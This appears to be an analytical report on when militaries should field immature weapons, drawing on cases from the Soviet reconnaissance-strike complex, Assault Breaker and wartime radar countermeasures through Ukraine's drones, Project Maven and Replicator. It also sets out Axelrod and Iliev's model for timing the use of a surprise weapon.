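The Soviets had a practical reason to worry, because their plans for a war in Europe relied on sending armies forward in waves, and NATO was looking for ways to destroy the second wave before it reached the front. Ogarkov tested his ideas in large exercises from 1980, and in 1983 his troops practised for a war in which both sides had guided weapons. The general staff also devised a response that needed few new electronics. Groups of armoured divisions would break into NATO's rear early in the war, before NATO could strike the waves behind them.

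The Soviet theorists' big mistake was to assume that both sides would acquire the new equipment at about the same rate, so that victory would go to whoever applied the idea faster and more widely. The CIA judged in 1985 that Soviet computer technology was as much as a decade behind America's. Moscow tried to buy or steal Western microelectronics, but Ogarkov admitted in the mid-1980s that the army did not have enough of the new weapons to change how it fought. In Afghanistan, Soviet troops linked reconnaissance, command and firepower in only a few local operations.

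Adamsky also blames politics. Ogarkov quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan and over what to buy, and lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the next year, rejected the large increase in military spending that the general staff wanted. Earlier leaders could have ordered factories to give the new weapons priority, but did not. Such an order could not have closed a ten-year gap in computing quickly, however, so Ogarkov would probably have failed even with a friendlier minister.

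### From Vietnam to Assault Breaker

The United States began with laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light that an aircrew shines on the target. By 1972 it had flown 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and lost 11 aircraft without knocking it out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Laser-guided bombs brought the bridge down that May. According to air force records cited by Watts, crews dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in the year to February 1973, and about half were direct hits.

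Reaching the target was still difficult. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned of its own work, describes a 1972 raid on another bridge. Sixteen aircraft carried the bombs, and 27 more went along to jam, confuse or attack the air defences. The next year, Israel lost more than a hundred combat aircraft in 18 days of war against Egypt and Syria, which had Soviet air defences.

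DARPA responded by paying for research into stealth aircraft. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, found a 1966 paper by the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate the radar reflections from certain shapes. Lockheed turned the formulae into a working computer program in less than six weeks. So the F-117 also began partly with a Soviet theory that the Soviet Union did not turn into a weapon.

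The F-117 is a partial precedent for haste, because the Pentagon hurried its construction but not the preparation for combat. After two demonstration aircraft had flown, the Pentagon ordered the F-117 on a four-year schedule that skipped the usual development and prototype stages. The air force then tested it extensively and devised new tactics for it, and its pilots had been flying it for years before the Gulf War.

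Assault Breaker, which DARPA started in 1978, was the first American attempt to connect all the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex. It was meant to work like this:

1. An airborne radar called Pave Mover, flying well behind the front, detects tanks deep in enemy territory.
2. A ground centre combines the radar's data with other intelligence and chooses a target.
3. A missile flies towards the area under its own guidance, and the radar aircraft corrects its course on the way.
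4. The missile releases small guided munitions over the tanks, and each one finds a tank by its heat or its radar reflection.

DARPA tested the components first, then joined more of them together in each round of trials. In December 1982, at a range in New Mexico, a missile released five munitions over five parked tanks and all five hit, though nobody was jamming the radar. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the programme, had worried from the start that the system was "fragile", since it depended on many links that no one had tried in combat.

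The armed services then split the system back into separate parts. The air force preferred to deliver weapons from manned aircraft and the army from its own launchers and helicopters, and neither wanted to depend on the other. Pressure from Congress in 1983 saved the radar aircraft and the missile, but as separate projects. The anti-tank munitions fared worse, and Watts reports that by 2007 the army had only 75 missiles that carried them.

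Still, the tests may have helped the United States before it fielded anything. Adamsky finds that Soviet analysts gave the Americans more credit for Assault Breaker than they deserved. Watts links the Soviet lag in this kind of technology to Gorbachev's decision to back down from military competition. Gorbachev had many other reasons, above all a failing economy, so we don't know how much precision weapons influenced his decision.

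American officials were slow to recognise the importance of their own precision-strike technology. In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky shows that US intelligence translated the Soviet writings and described the reconnaissance-strike complex correctly, yet predicted that none of this technology would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. Soviet authors and American specialists each attributed the complex to the other side. According to a review of Adamsky's book *The Culture of Military Innovation*, Israel had followed both sides and was the first to fight in this way, in Lebanon in 1982.

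The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, gave the question to Andrew Krepinevich in December 1990. His assessment, which began circulating in 1992, compared the 1991 Gulf War to the tank attack at Cambrai, describing both as first large trials of immature technology.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The air force sent one important system, JSTARS, to that war while it was still in flight testing. JSTARS was a converted airliner with a radar, descended from Pave Mover, that could track vehicles over a wide area, and the two aircraft sent to the Gulf tracked moving Iraqi vehicles. Van Atta and colleagues count this as a success, and think it took the war to get the aircraft into service after a decade in which other projects came first. The Predator drone similarly flew over Bosnia about a year after its first flight, and was still officially a prototype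 when it fired missiles in Afghanistan.

Both systems are good examples of early fielding working. Each did something commanders had no other good way of doing, and commanders gave up little to get it. If the JSTARS radar had failed, the coalition would have been in roughly the same position as if it had never had the radar. Iraq could also do little to interfere with either system.

But the full complex did not exist in 1991. Aircrews sometimes saw an Iraqi Scud missile take off and still could not find the mobile launcher. The best check on what the new weapons achieved is *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It found no confirmed case of a mobile Scud launcher being destroyed during the campaign. It also compared the claims of the Pentagon and manufacturers with the wartime records. The table compares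 the study's findings with figures that others have quoted; Overy takes the first two from Krepinevich.

| Measure, 1991 air campaign | Figure often quoted | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Guided share of munitions | 10 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Guided share of damage | 85 per cent | Records cannot settle it for most targets |
| F-117 strikes that hit | 80 per cent | 41 to 60 per cent |
| Advanced laser-guided bombs per target | One | Four on average, in a sample of 20 targets |

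The 85 per cent figure for damage matters most to the argument but has the weakest support. Different aircraft often dropped guided and unguided bombs on the same target, and analysts examined the damage only after several attacks. They assessed only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in GAO's data. GAO does report that guided weapons accounted for about 84 per cent of the cost of munitions, since an ordinary bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000. The similarity between the two percentages may be a coincidence, but the damage figure should not be treated as a measurement.

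The two F-117 figures are closer than they look, because the Pentagon's is a share of bombs dropped and GAO's is a share of planned strikes, a quarter of which ended without a bomb being released. Applying the Pentagon's 80 per cent to the remaining three-quarters gives 60 per cent, GAO's upper figure. GAO's lower figure reflects doubts about roughly a third of the reported hits.

*GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked an earlier summary of the study for giving the impression that stealth and guided weapons had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes the air force, but the criticism had merit. GAO itself accepted that hitting small targets took clearly fewer guided bombs than unguided ones. Watts cites a Pentagon advisory board's estimate that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to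 20 tons of unguided ones. Guided weapons did far more than their 8 per cent share suggests, though no one can say exactly how much more.

GAO's stronger warning was that conditions had favored the coalition. The coalition had almost six months to prepare, the desert suited air attack, and Iraq used few if any electronic countermeasures. Even so, cloud, smoke and humidity often blinded the sensors that guided the weapons.

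### How the weapons matured

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 60 per cent of the munitions in the American air campaign were guided. The number of unguided munitions fell from over 210,000 in 1991 to under 10,000. Much of the change came from the JDAM, a kit costing about $27,000 that turns an ordinary bomb into one guided by satellite signals, which cloud and smoke do not block.

The United States could also make the kits in quantity, while Ogarkov never had an industry that could do anything similar. In late 2001, US forces in Afghanistan used about half of a stock of roughly 10,000 kits in nine weeks. The manufacturer raised output from 750 a month to 2,000 by October 2002, and a second production line opened in 2003 to bring it to 5,000.

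The weapons had three decades of trials and combat to improve through, from the laser-guided bombs of 1972 to the air campaign of 2003. The networks took longer. American special forces learned to find and strike individual insurgent leaders within minutes, but only after years of trying in Iraq and Afghanistan. This supports the view that militaries learn by fielding immature systems, though the enemies in those years could rarely exploit a system's faults.

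### Does a twenty-year lead count as lasting?

Watts found in 2013 that the United States still had a near monopoly on long-range precision strike, two decades after many analysts had expected it to spread quickly. One reason he gives is that other countries had less need of it. Russia had the technical ability but neither the money nor a pressing use for it, and the Europeans would not pay for it. The other is that the networks it relies on were extremely hard to build and keep running in combat.

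The simpler parts spread much faster. By 2013 at least ten countries, including Iran, were making short-range guided weapons, which need no elaborate network to hit a fixed target. The US Army was developing a guidance kit for ordinary artillery shells that was meant to cost less than $3,000. Horowitz's theory would predict this pattern, since a state can buy a guided shell but has to reorganise its forces to run a network.

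The monopoly was already under threat. Frank Kendall, who returned to the Pentagon in 2010 and later ran its weapons buying, warned that American technological superiority was "not assured" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*). China was building accurate missiles to threaten American bases and ships. By 2024 Overy judged that the American lead was "slender at best" and that Russia and China had caught up rapidly. That is hard to reconcile with Watts's two decades, unless one counts only from when those countries began to spend seriously.

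The United States had a very long lead in precision strike, but twenty years is not a lasting advantage in the strict sense, because the gain has largely disappeared as other countries copied the technology. The lead was still very valuable, since the United States fought four major air campaigns between 1991 and 2003 against enemies with nothing comparable. A government that could count on a two-decade lead might reasonably accept many early failures to get it. But it could not count on one against a rival with the money, the factories and a strong reason to catch up. The United States faced no such rival for most of that time, as was also the case with stealth.

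The American lead in precision strike did not bring victory in every kind of war. In 1993 the Office of Net Assessment described a possible "street fighter" state that would accept heavy punishment and fight in terrain where precision weapons helped least. American forces spent much of the next two decades fighting enemies of roughly that kind in Afghanistan and Iraq.

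## Does showing a new weapon early help the enemy counter it?

Iraq had few means of countering American precision weapons in 1991, but a stronger rival would start working on a counter as soon as it saw a new weapon in use. It might learn only that such a weapon is possible, as every government learned from Hiroshima. Repeated use shows it more, including the weapon's range and the conditions in which it fails. If the rival captures one, its engineers can take it apart, and capture is more likely with immature weapons because more of them break down or land in the wrong place. The rival still has to draw the right conclusion, which Germany largely failed to do after it saw British tanks in 1916.

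### Foil strips over Hamburg

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered that aircraft could cheaply blind radar by dropping strips of aluminium foil cut to half the radar's wavelength, but for more than a year neither country did so. Each strip reflected the signal strongly, so a cloud of them looked like many aircraft. The British called the strips Window.

The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says that each side held back for fear the other would copy the idea. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, warned that Germany could use it in a new bombing campaign against British cities. According to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, German trials in 1942 alarmed Goering so much that he banned further experiments, even those meant to find a defence.

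The British argument for delaying Window, strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, became much weaker in December 1942, when an intercepted message revealed that the Germans knew about the strips and were afraid to use them. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff, had been pressing for Window because German night fighters were becoming more dangerous. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he said that after the intercept nobody could object that Window would teach the Germans anything. Churchill approved its use for July 1943, once engineers had modified British radars to cope with similar strips.

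On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 bombers heading for Hamburg dropped 92 million radar-reflecting strips, which produced as many radar echoes as 11,000 aircraft. Searchlights wandered, and German controllers could not guide their fighters. Britain lost 1.5 per cent of the bombers, against 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

Losses in the next three raids on the city rose to 2.2, 3.6 and then 4.1 per cent. The Germans had realised that the cloud of false echoes showed where the bomber formation was going, so they stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the formation's route. Less than four weeks after the first Hamburg raid, fighters using this method destroyed 7 per cent of the bombers attacking Peenemünde, where Germany was developing the V-2. By early 1944 most German night fighters also had a new radar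 that worked on frequencies the strips did not affect.

Window kept some value even then, because it still confused the radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns. On one night in March 1944, strong winds scattered the strips and 72 bombers were lost. O'Dell attributes 50 of those losses to radar-guided guns.

Germany began using foil in October 1943, as Lindemann had feared. The foil seriously disrupted British radar the following January, but Germany had too few bombers left to gain much from it. Jones was probably right that Britain waited too long, but Britain at least used the delay to protect its own radars, whereas Goering's ban left Germany with no defence ready.

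### The mine on the mudflats

In November 1939 Germany lost the secret of its magnetic mine by dropping one badly. The mine lay on the seabed and exploded when a passing ship's magnetic field moved a needle inside it. Minesweepers normally cleared floating mines by cutting the cables that held them in place, which didn't work on magnetic mines because they had no cables. Stanley (2020) writes in *Minesweeping in the Second World War* that Britain was losing four or five merchant ships a day and could barely keep the Port of London open.

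The navy knew that magnetic mines were possible, because Britain had laid some in 1918. A 1919 report, quoted in the official history's chapter *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, had urged regular experiments on ways to destroy them. But the government cut the money for a mine-destroying ship from the navy's 1939 budget. Hulls that were cracked but had no holes soon suggested that Germany was using magnetic mines. To sweep them reliably, the navy needed to know exactly what set them off.

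Late that November, British machine-gunners fired at a German seaplane over the Thames estuary, which dropped its load and fled. Two mines landed on mudflats near Shoeburyness. The crew were supposed to remove a copper strip to arm a device that would explode if anyone disturbed the mine, but they were in too much of a hurry, according to Simpson's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines*. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry emptied his pockets of metal, waded out and unscrewed the detonators. The physicist Albert Wood then took the magnetic fuse apart in Portsmouth, according to the Australian War Memorial.

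Within five months, the navy had fitted about 2,000 ships with electric cables that cancelled their magnetic fields. Pairs of minesweepers towed other cables that imitated a ship's field and set off the mines from a safe distance. These minesweepers had cleared 300 mines by the end of June 1940.

Germany kept changing the mine. In May 1940 it introduced versions that responded to the opposite magnetic polarity, so sweepers had to cover every channel twice. By August some mines stayed inactive for a time or let several ships pass before exploding. In October Germany introduced a mine that responded to sound. The British recovered one near Porthcawl in Wales within weeks, and before the end of the year they were fitting ships with a vibrating hammer to set such mines off.

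The history site Weapons and Warfare criticises the head of the German navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, for using his few magnetic mines in small numbers instead of saving them for a decisive effort. Haig's critics made the same complaint about the tank, but it is stronger here because the British responded so quickly. But Britain had magnetic mines of its own and might have prepared a defence while Raeder built up his stock.

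Germany held back a later mine, which responded to the change in water pressure under a passing ship, until the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. The mine did not stop the invasion, but Stanley says the Allies had no effective counter to it and had to slow their build-up of troops ashore.

### When to use up a surprise

In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) grouped new weapons with broken codes and double agents as resources for surprise, because using any of them risks revealing it. A state must therefore decide whether to use such a resource now or save it for a more important occasion.

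Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this into a model of an attacker who knows of a weakness in an enemy's computers. It uses five quantities:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the attacker would gain by using the weapon now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
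- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the value today of one unit of gain next year.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the weapon.

Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* the average stakes when they do. The weapon's total value, *V*, is then

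*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

The first part covers years when the attacker uses the weapon and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.5.

| Use the weapon when the stakes are | Value if *P* = 0.5 | Value if *P* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6.36 | 6.36 |
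| 2 or more | 6.06 | 6.91 |
| 3 or more | 5.45 | 7.23 |
| 4 or more | 4.55 | 7.19 |
| 5 or more | 3.33 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 4.71 |

When persistence is 0.5, the weapon is equally likely to stop working whether the attacker hides it or uses it, so the attacker should use it whatever the stakes. When persistence is 0.95, the attacker should wait until the stakes reach 3, but waiting adds only about 14 per cent to the weapon's value.

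The attacker gains much more from waiting when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as in war. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence still at 0.95, the attacker should wait for a roll worth at least 16. The weapon is then worth 28.6, compared with 19.1 if the attacker uses it every year. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders that a quiet period may only mean that the enemy is saving its best weapons.

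The model can also cover an immature weapon. Using a weapon now puts *w*(*P* − *S*)*V* of its future value at risk, which is about 2.9 on the ordinary die when *P* is 0.95. An attacker should use a mature weapon if the stakes are higher than that. Suppose the weapon is 60 per cent effective this year and will be fully effective next year, but using it early reveals just as much. Stakes of 4 would bring a gain of only 2.4, so the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 5. If persistence is no higher than stealth, using the weapon puts no future value at risk, and the attacker should use even the immature version at once.

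Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, probably would not have stayed usable for long if its makers had held it back. It depended on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its makers had good reason to use it soon.

The probabilities are hard to estimate, as one of the paper's examples shows. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Axelrod and Iliev judged that China had acted too early and could not use the threat again, because importers would find other suppliers. But in 2025 China restricted exports again, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Importers had known about the weakness for fifteen years without fixing it. A weapon's chance of surviving use therefore depends on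 both what the enemy learns and how well it responds.

The model has only one attacker, so it cannot represent the British fear that Germany would copy Window. It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from using a weapon, although learning is one of the main reasons advocates give for fielding early.

### When showing a weapon deters

A state cannot frighten anyone with a weapon it hides. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) suggests that governments consider whether they have other ways to do the same job and how easily the enemy could counter a secret capability before revealing it. Revealing it makes most sense when the state has a substitute and the enemy is likely to respond slowly or badly.

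In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring told them about the tracking, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence force was likely to resist an expensive change to its communications.

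A military can reveal a new weapon's capabilities while hiding the technical details, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*, a response to a later article by Green and Long. He also points out that troops may use a secret weapon badly if they have never practised with it, as happened with France's mitrailleuse in 1870.

The Assault Breaker trials suggest that a weapon can deter an enemy without being fielded. Fielding an unreliable weapon could even weaken deterrence if the enemy sees it fail.

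### What a fielded AI system gives away

An enemy can learn a good deal about an AI system without stealing it. Watching how a drone or surveillance system reacts may reveal which objects it notices, which it ignores and how long it takes to respond. The enemy can then test its guesses with decoys. If it captured a drone with the AI model on board, its engineers could run the tests in a laboratory as often as they liked.

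Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent days training a system to detect US Marines as they walked around, then challenged eight of them to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small fir tree. The system had learned to recognize people walking, so it missed them. Finding such a fault in a trial is useful because engineers can correct it before an enemy learns of it.

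The argument for secrecy is weaker for commercial models such as those on GenAI.mil. Whether or not the Pentagon uses these models, rivals can study the public versions and even train their own models on the outputs (distillation). Weaknesses in one model also often appear in others. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, persistence is low, which favours early use. By contrast, rivals may have little chance to study the connections to sensors and weapons in Hegseth's Agent Network until they go into service.

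### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a capable enemy can respond. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur shells at first hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within six weeks.

Jamming also breaks the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the reasons. Russia had already begun using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's signals without radio. Ukraine copied them, and by 2025 both armies used them in large numbers. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but jammers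 cannot affect it, so troops hung nets over roads and carried shotguns to stop the drones.

Another answer is software that lets some drones lock on to a target by camera and fly the last stretch without a pilot. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that drones with autonomous navigation succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled comparison, but even half that improvement would matter.

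Software changes can also defeat expensive defences. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September. Officials believed Russia had altered its missiles to manoeuvre in the last part of their flight. Shortages of interceptors and Russia's choice of targets may explain part of the fall.

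Sometimes a third party can supply the countermeasure. In January 2026 Russian forces were attaching Starlink satellite terminals to drones, which made the drones hard to jam. Ukraine asked SpaceX, which runs Starlink, for help, and within weeks the company had blocked terminals that Ukraine had not approved.

### Can software updates stay ahead?

Updates can restore an advantage if they arrive quickly enough. Suppose the enemy needs *c* weeks to counter each new version, and the side that fielded it then needs *u* weeks to issue a fix. The system works as intended *c*/(*c* + *u*) of the time. If the enemy takes six weeks and the fix takes two, that is 75 per cent. If the fix waits a year for a security authorisation, it falls to about 10 per cent. Hegseth's demand for fast updates and his impatience with slow authorisations are therefore reasonable.

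The calculation assumes that each fix works. A rushed, untested update may fix one fault but create another, and every version gives the enemy more to study. Software also cannot solve every problem. No update would have made a radio-controlled drone as resistant to jamming as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone without a camera cannot recognise a target by sight.

A force can shorten the wait by preparing the next version before the enemy has countered the current one. Britain did this with Oboe, a radio system that guided bombers to their targets. In January 1944 the Germans recovered a set from a crashed aircraft and were jamming the signals within a week. According to O'Dell, the hit rate dropped from 90 per cent to less than 25 per cent. But the British had expected this and switched at once to versions they had ready on other wavelengths. They also kept transmitting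 the old signal, which fooled the Germans for more than six months.

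## How much does a military learn by fielding a system early?

When a state fields a weapon early, its enemy learns about it, but so do its own troops and engineers. General David Berger, who led the US Marine Corps until 2023, thinks this is a good reason to hurry. On the panel in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said of troops in the field: "Give them a 60% solution, they'll figure it out."

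Some faults appear only when troops use a machine, because engineers cannot anticipate everything that will happen to it in service. Operators also find uses that the designers never considered, and an army rarely rewrites its tactics, training and budgets around equipment it does not own. If this is right, a force that spends two more years on tests may get a better machine, but it delays learning much of what it needs to know about fighting with that machine.

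### Learning by using

Economists first studied this kind of improvement in factories. In the 1930s T. P. Wright showed that aircraft became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them, an effect that Kenneth Arrow later called learning by doing. Nathan Rosenberg added "learning by using", which benefits the people who operate the finished product. In his example, the cost of maintaining a jet engine might fall to 30 per cent of its original level after a decade in service. If an air force bought aircraft but never flew them, the manufacturer would still gain experience, but the air force's pilots and mechanics would not.

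*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines how use revealed faults in two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. Factory staff found 27 problems serious enough to repair, 22 of which had surprised both them and the designers. The placing machine's camera, for example, could not see the markings on yellow boards, because the factory had sent the designers only green samples. Components also slid out of place because the laboratory had tested the machine with adhesive tape, which was easier to handle than solder paste.

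In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem existed while the engineers were designing the machine. In ten of those, the engineers already had the information but had not seen why it mattered. The other seven problems arose because somebody changed something after the machine arrived. In one case, engineers working on another part of the process made a plastic coating thinner, and the inspection machine's laser began to measure the wrong surface.

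Two machines in one company are a small sample, and a factory has no enemy trying to make them fail. Still, the split suggests that better trials could have caught as many as two-thirds of the surprises, while the rest depended on later events.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By December a team of 12 had sent software to a special operations unit to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in video from ScanEagle, a small drone. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of old video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Officials told Government Executive for *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of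 the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week, during which the team updated it six times.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, gives a less flattering account. The first operators, working in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

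Both accounts could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the real objects, but 56 per cent of its detections are false. Officials also had an obvious reason to announce an early success.

On either account, the team learned quickly and at little risk, because analysts could ignore the software or unplug it. But the team may not have needed to field the software to learn most of this. The drones were already sending back video, so engineers could have run the software on it in the background and compared the results with the analysts' work.

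Maven spread quickly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) reported about half a dozen locations in May, and Kraus reports more than 60 sites that year. The project also began work on a common display for its data and detections, which became the Maven Smart System.

The best-documented improvements came from exercises. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began a series called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the system to find targets and pass them to units that could fire at them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes 90-day rounds of development timed to fit these exercises. Engineers sat beside the soldiers and watched them work. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers told the developers, who improved it. Soldiers also turned algorithms off when accuracy dropped. The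 Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the time to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute.

Probasco also reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That would be roughly a hundredfold gain in productivity, but the smaller team was working against practice targets in an exercise, which is easier than targeting in a war.

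The corps soon used the Maven Smart System to support Ukraine in its war with Russia. After some early technical trouble in 2022, the corps was passing Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. That growth suggests troops found it useful, though the number of users doesn't measure how often the software was right.

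### Drone makers at the front

Ukraine's drone units have much closer contact with their suppliers than most armies do. Through the Brave1 Market platform, manufacturers deal directly with front-line test units and the defence ministry. *Closing the Loop* (Olsen, Hillion and Smith, 2026), a study by Harvard graduate students, puts the time from a unit's feedback to an updated product at two to four weeks. The Pioneer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* reports that some crews reuse even single-use drones to look for weaknesses.

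Some suppliers learn more slowly than this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the fast ones usually build their drones in or near Ukraine, send software updates over the air and keep their engineers in touch with front-line units. The slow ones leave a design unchanged for months at a time and test it on their own ranges with their own pilots. Both groups have drones in the war, so fielding alone does not explain why some learn faster.

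The most ambitious claim about this kind of learning comes from the Hudson Institute, which is conservative and favours a stronger US military. In March 2026 Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, argued that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons. They call this "Adaptation in Contact" and describe it as a loop:

1. Fighting and intelligence work produce data.
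2. Engineers and commanders use the data to revise software, tactics and equipment.
3. The force receives the tested changes before the enemy can react to the previous ones.

Advocates of early fielding cite Ukraine's sea drones as their main example. Operators and engineers used data from each engagement to revise the hulls, payloads and software, and a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water. Ukraine's missiles deserve some of the credit, since they sank the fleet's flagship in April 2022.

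Clark and colleagues want the Pentagon to invest in "digital rails", meaning data links to engineers, simulators for testing changes, and secure channels that can update equipment in hours. They think the first military to build them could gain an advantage that rivals may never overcome. But Russia has learned to adapt too. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia tries out changes to its long-range attack drones in combat, mass-produces the ones that work and drops the rest, all within weeks. Clark and colleagues' Hudson proposal also gives little support for skipping tests, because it includes simulated trials of each change before troops receive it. It is mainly a case for faster updates, which a force could make to mature systems as well as immature ones.

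### Replicator's target and result

The United States tried to speed up fielding in peacetime with a programme called Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 and promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems in multiple domains (land, sea or air) within 18 to 24 months. The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. Some of the systems were new, while others, such as the Switchblade attack drone, were already in use in Ukraine.

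The Replicator programme probably missed its August 2025 deadline. T. S. Allen, who directed part of the programme until that summer, told a Brookings panel that his team had delivered hundreds of drones when he left and had thousands more on order. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also cites a former official's figure of hundreds. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop a total (*DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*, 2025). Hicks and Sherman, who are defending their own work in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), say the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025 but admit they do not know whether it met the August target.

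Allen's best evidence of learning comes from one army brigade. It had no modern drones when its commander took over, and a year later he found in exercises that Replicator's drones were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. There are no public figures on how many of those faults the army has fixed. Hicks set the target as a number of drones, so meeting it would have shown that factories could deliver but would not have measured how much troops had learned.

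A later Pentagon programme, Drone Dominance, holds competitive trials before buying. It has also run late, though the trials do not seem to be the reason. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that more than five months after the first competition, manufacturers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, all of which were due within four and a half months.

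### When use teaches and when it does not

Troops learn little from a system if they hardly use it or cannot tell whether it worked. Someone has to trace each failure to its cause and have the authority to change the system. The military must also be able to withstand the failures. The table shows rough judgements of how well four cases meet these conditions.

| Condition | Maven on drone video, 2017 | Attack drones in Ukraine | US brigade's drones in peacetime | Missile defence |
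|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent trials | Yes | Yes | Some | Rarely |
| Visible outcomes | Yes, to analysts | Usually, by camera | Yes, to operators | Often unclear |
| Errors traced to causes | Yes | Often | Rarely | With difficulty |
| Authority to change the system | Yes | Yes | Very little | Yes, but slowly |
| Tolerable cost of failure | Yes | Yes, by wartime standards | Yes, in training | No |

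The peacetime column describes the 173rd Airborne Brigade, an American quick-reaction force based in Italy, which Olsen and colleagues studied. The brigade had replaced its old Raven drone with the Skydio X10D. The new drone's advertised range was 12 kilometres, but operators lost contact with it at less than two. Controllers took ten minutes to start, and some batteries did not fit. One operator told the researchers that no one had ever asked for his opinion of the system.

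The brigade's drones produced flight logs on every mission, but nobody analysed them. Complaints changed as they passed up the chain of command, until a faulty product looked like a lack of training. When Hegseth ordered that units get more power to buy their own drones, the brigade tried to use it, but officials above it repeatedly refused. Olsen once commanded a company in the brigade and now runs a firm that makes planning software for front-line units, so he has a commercial interest in closer ties between soldiers and suppliers. Even allowing for that, his account shows how an army can field a system, watch it fail and not improve it.

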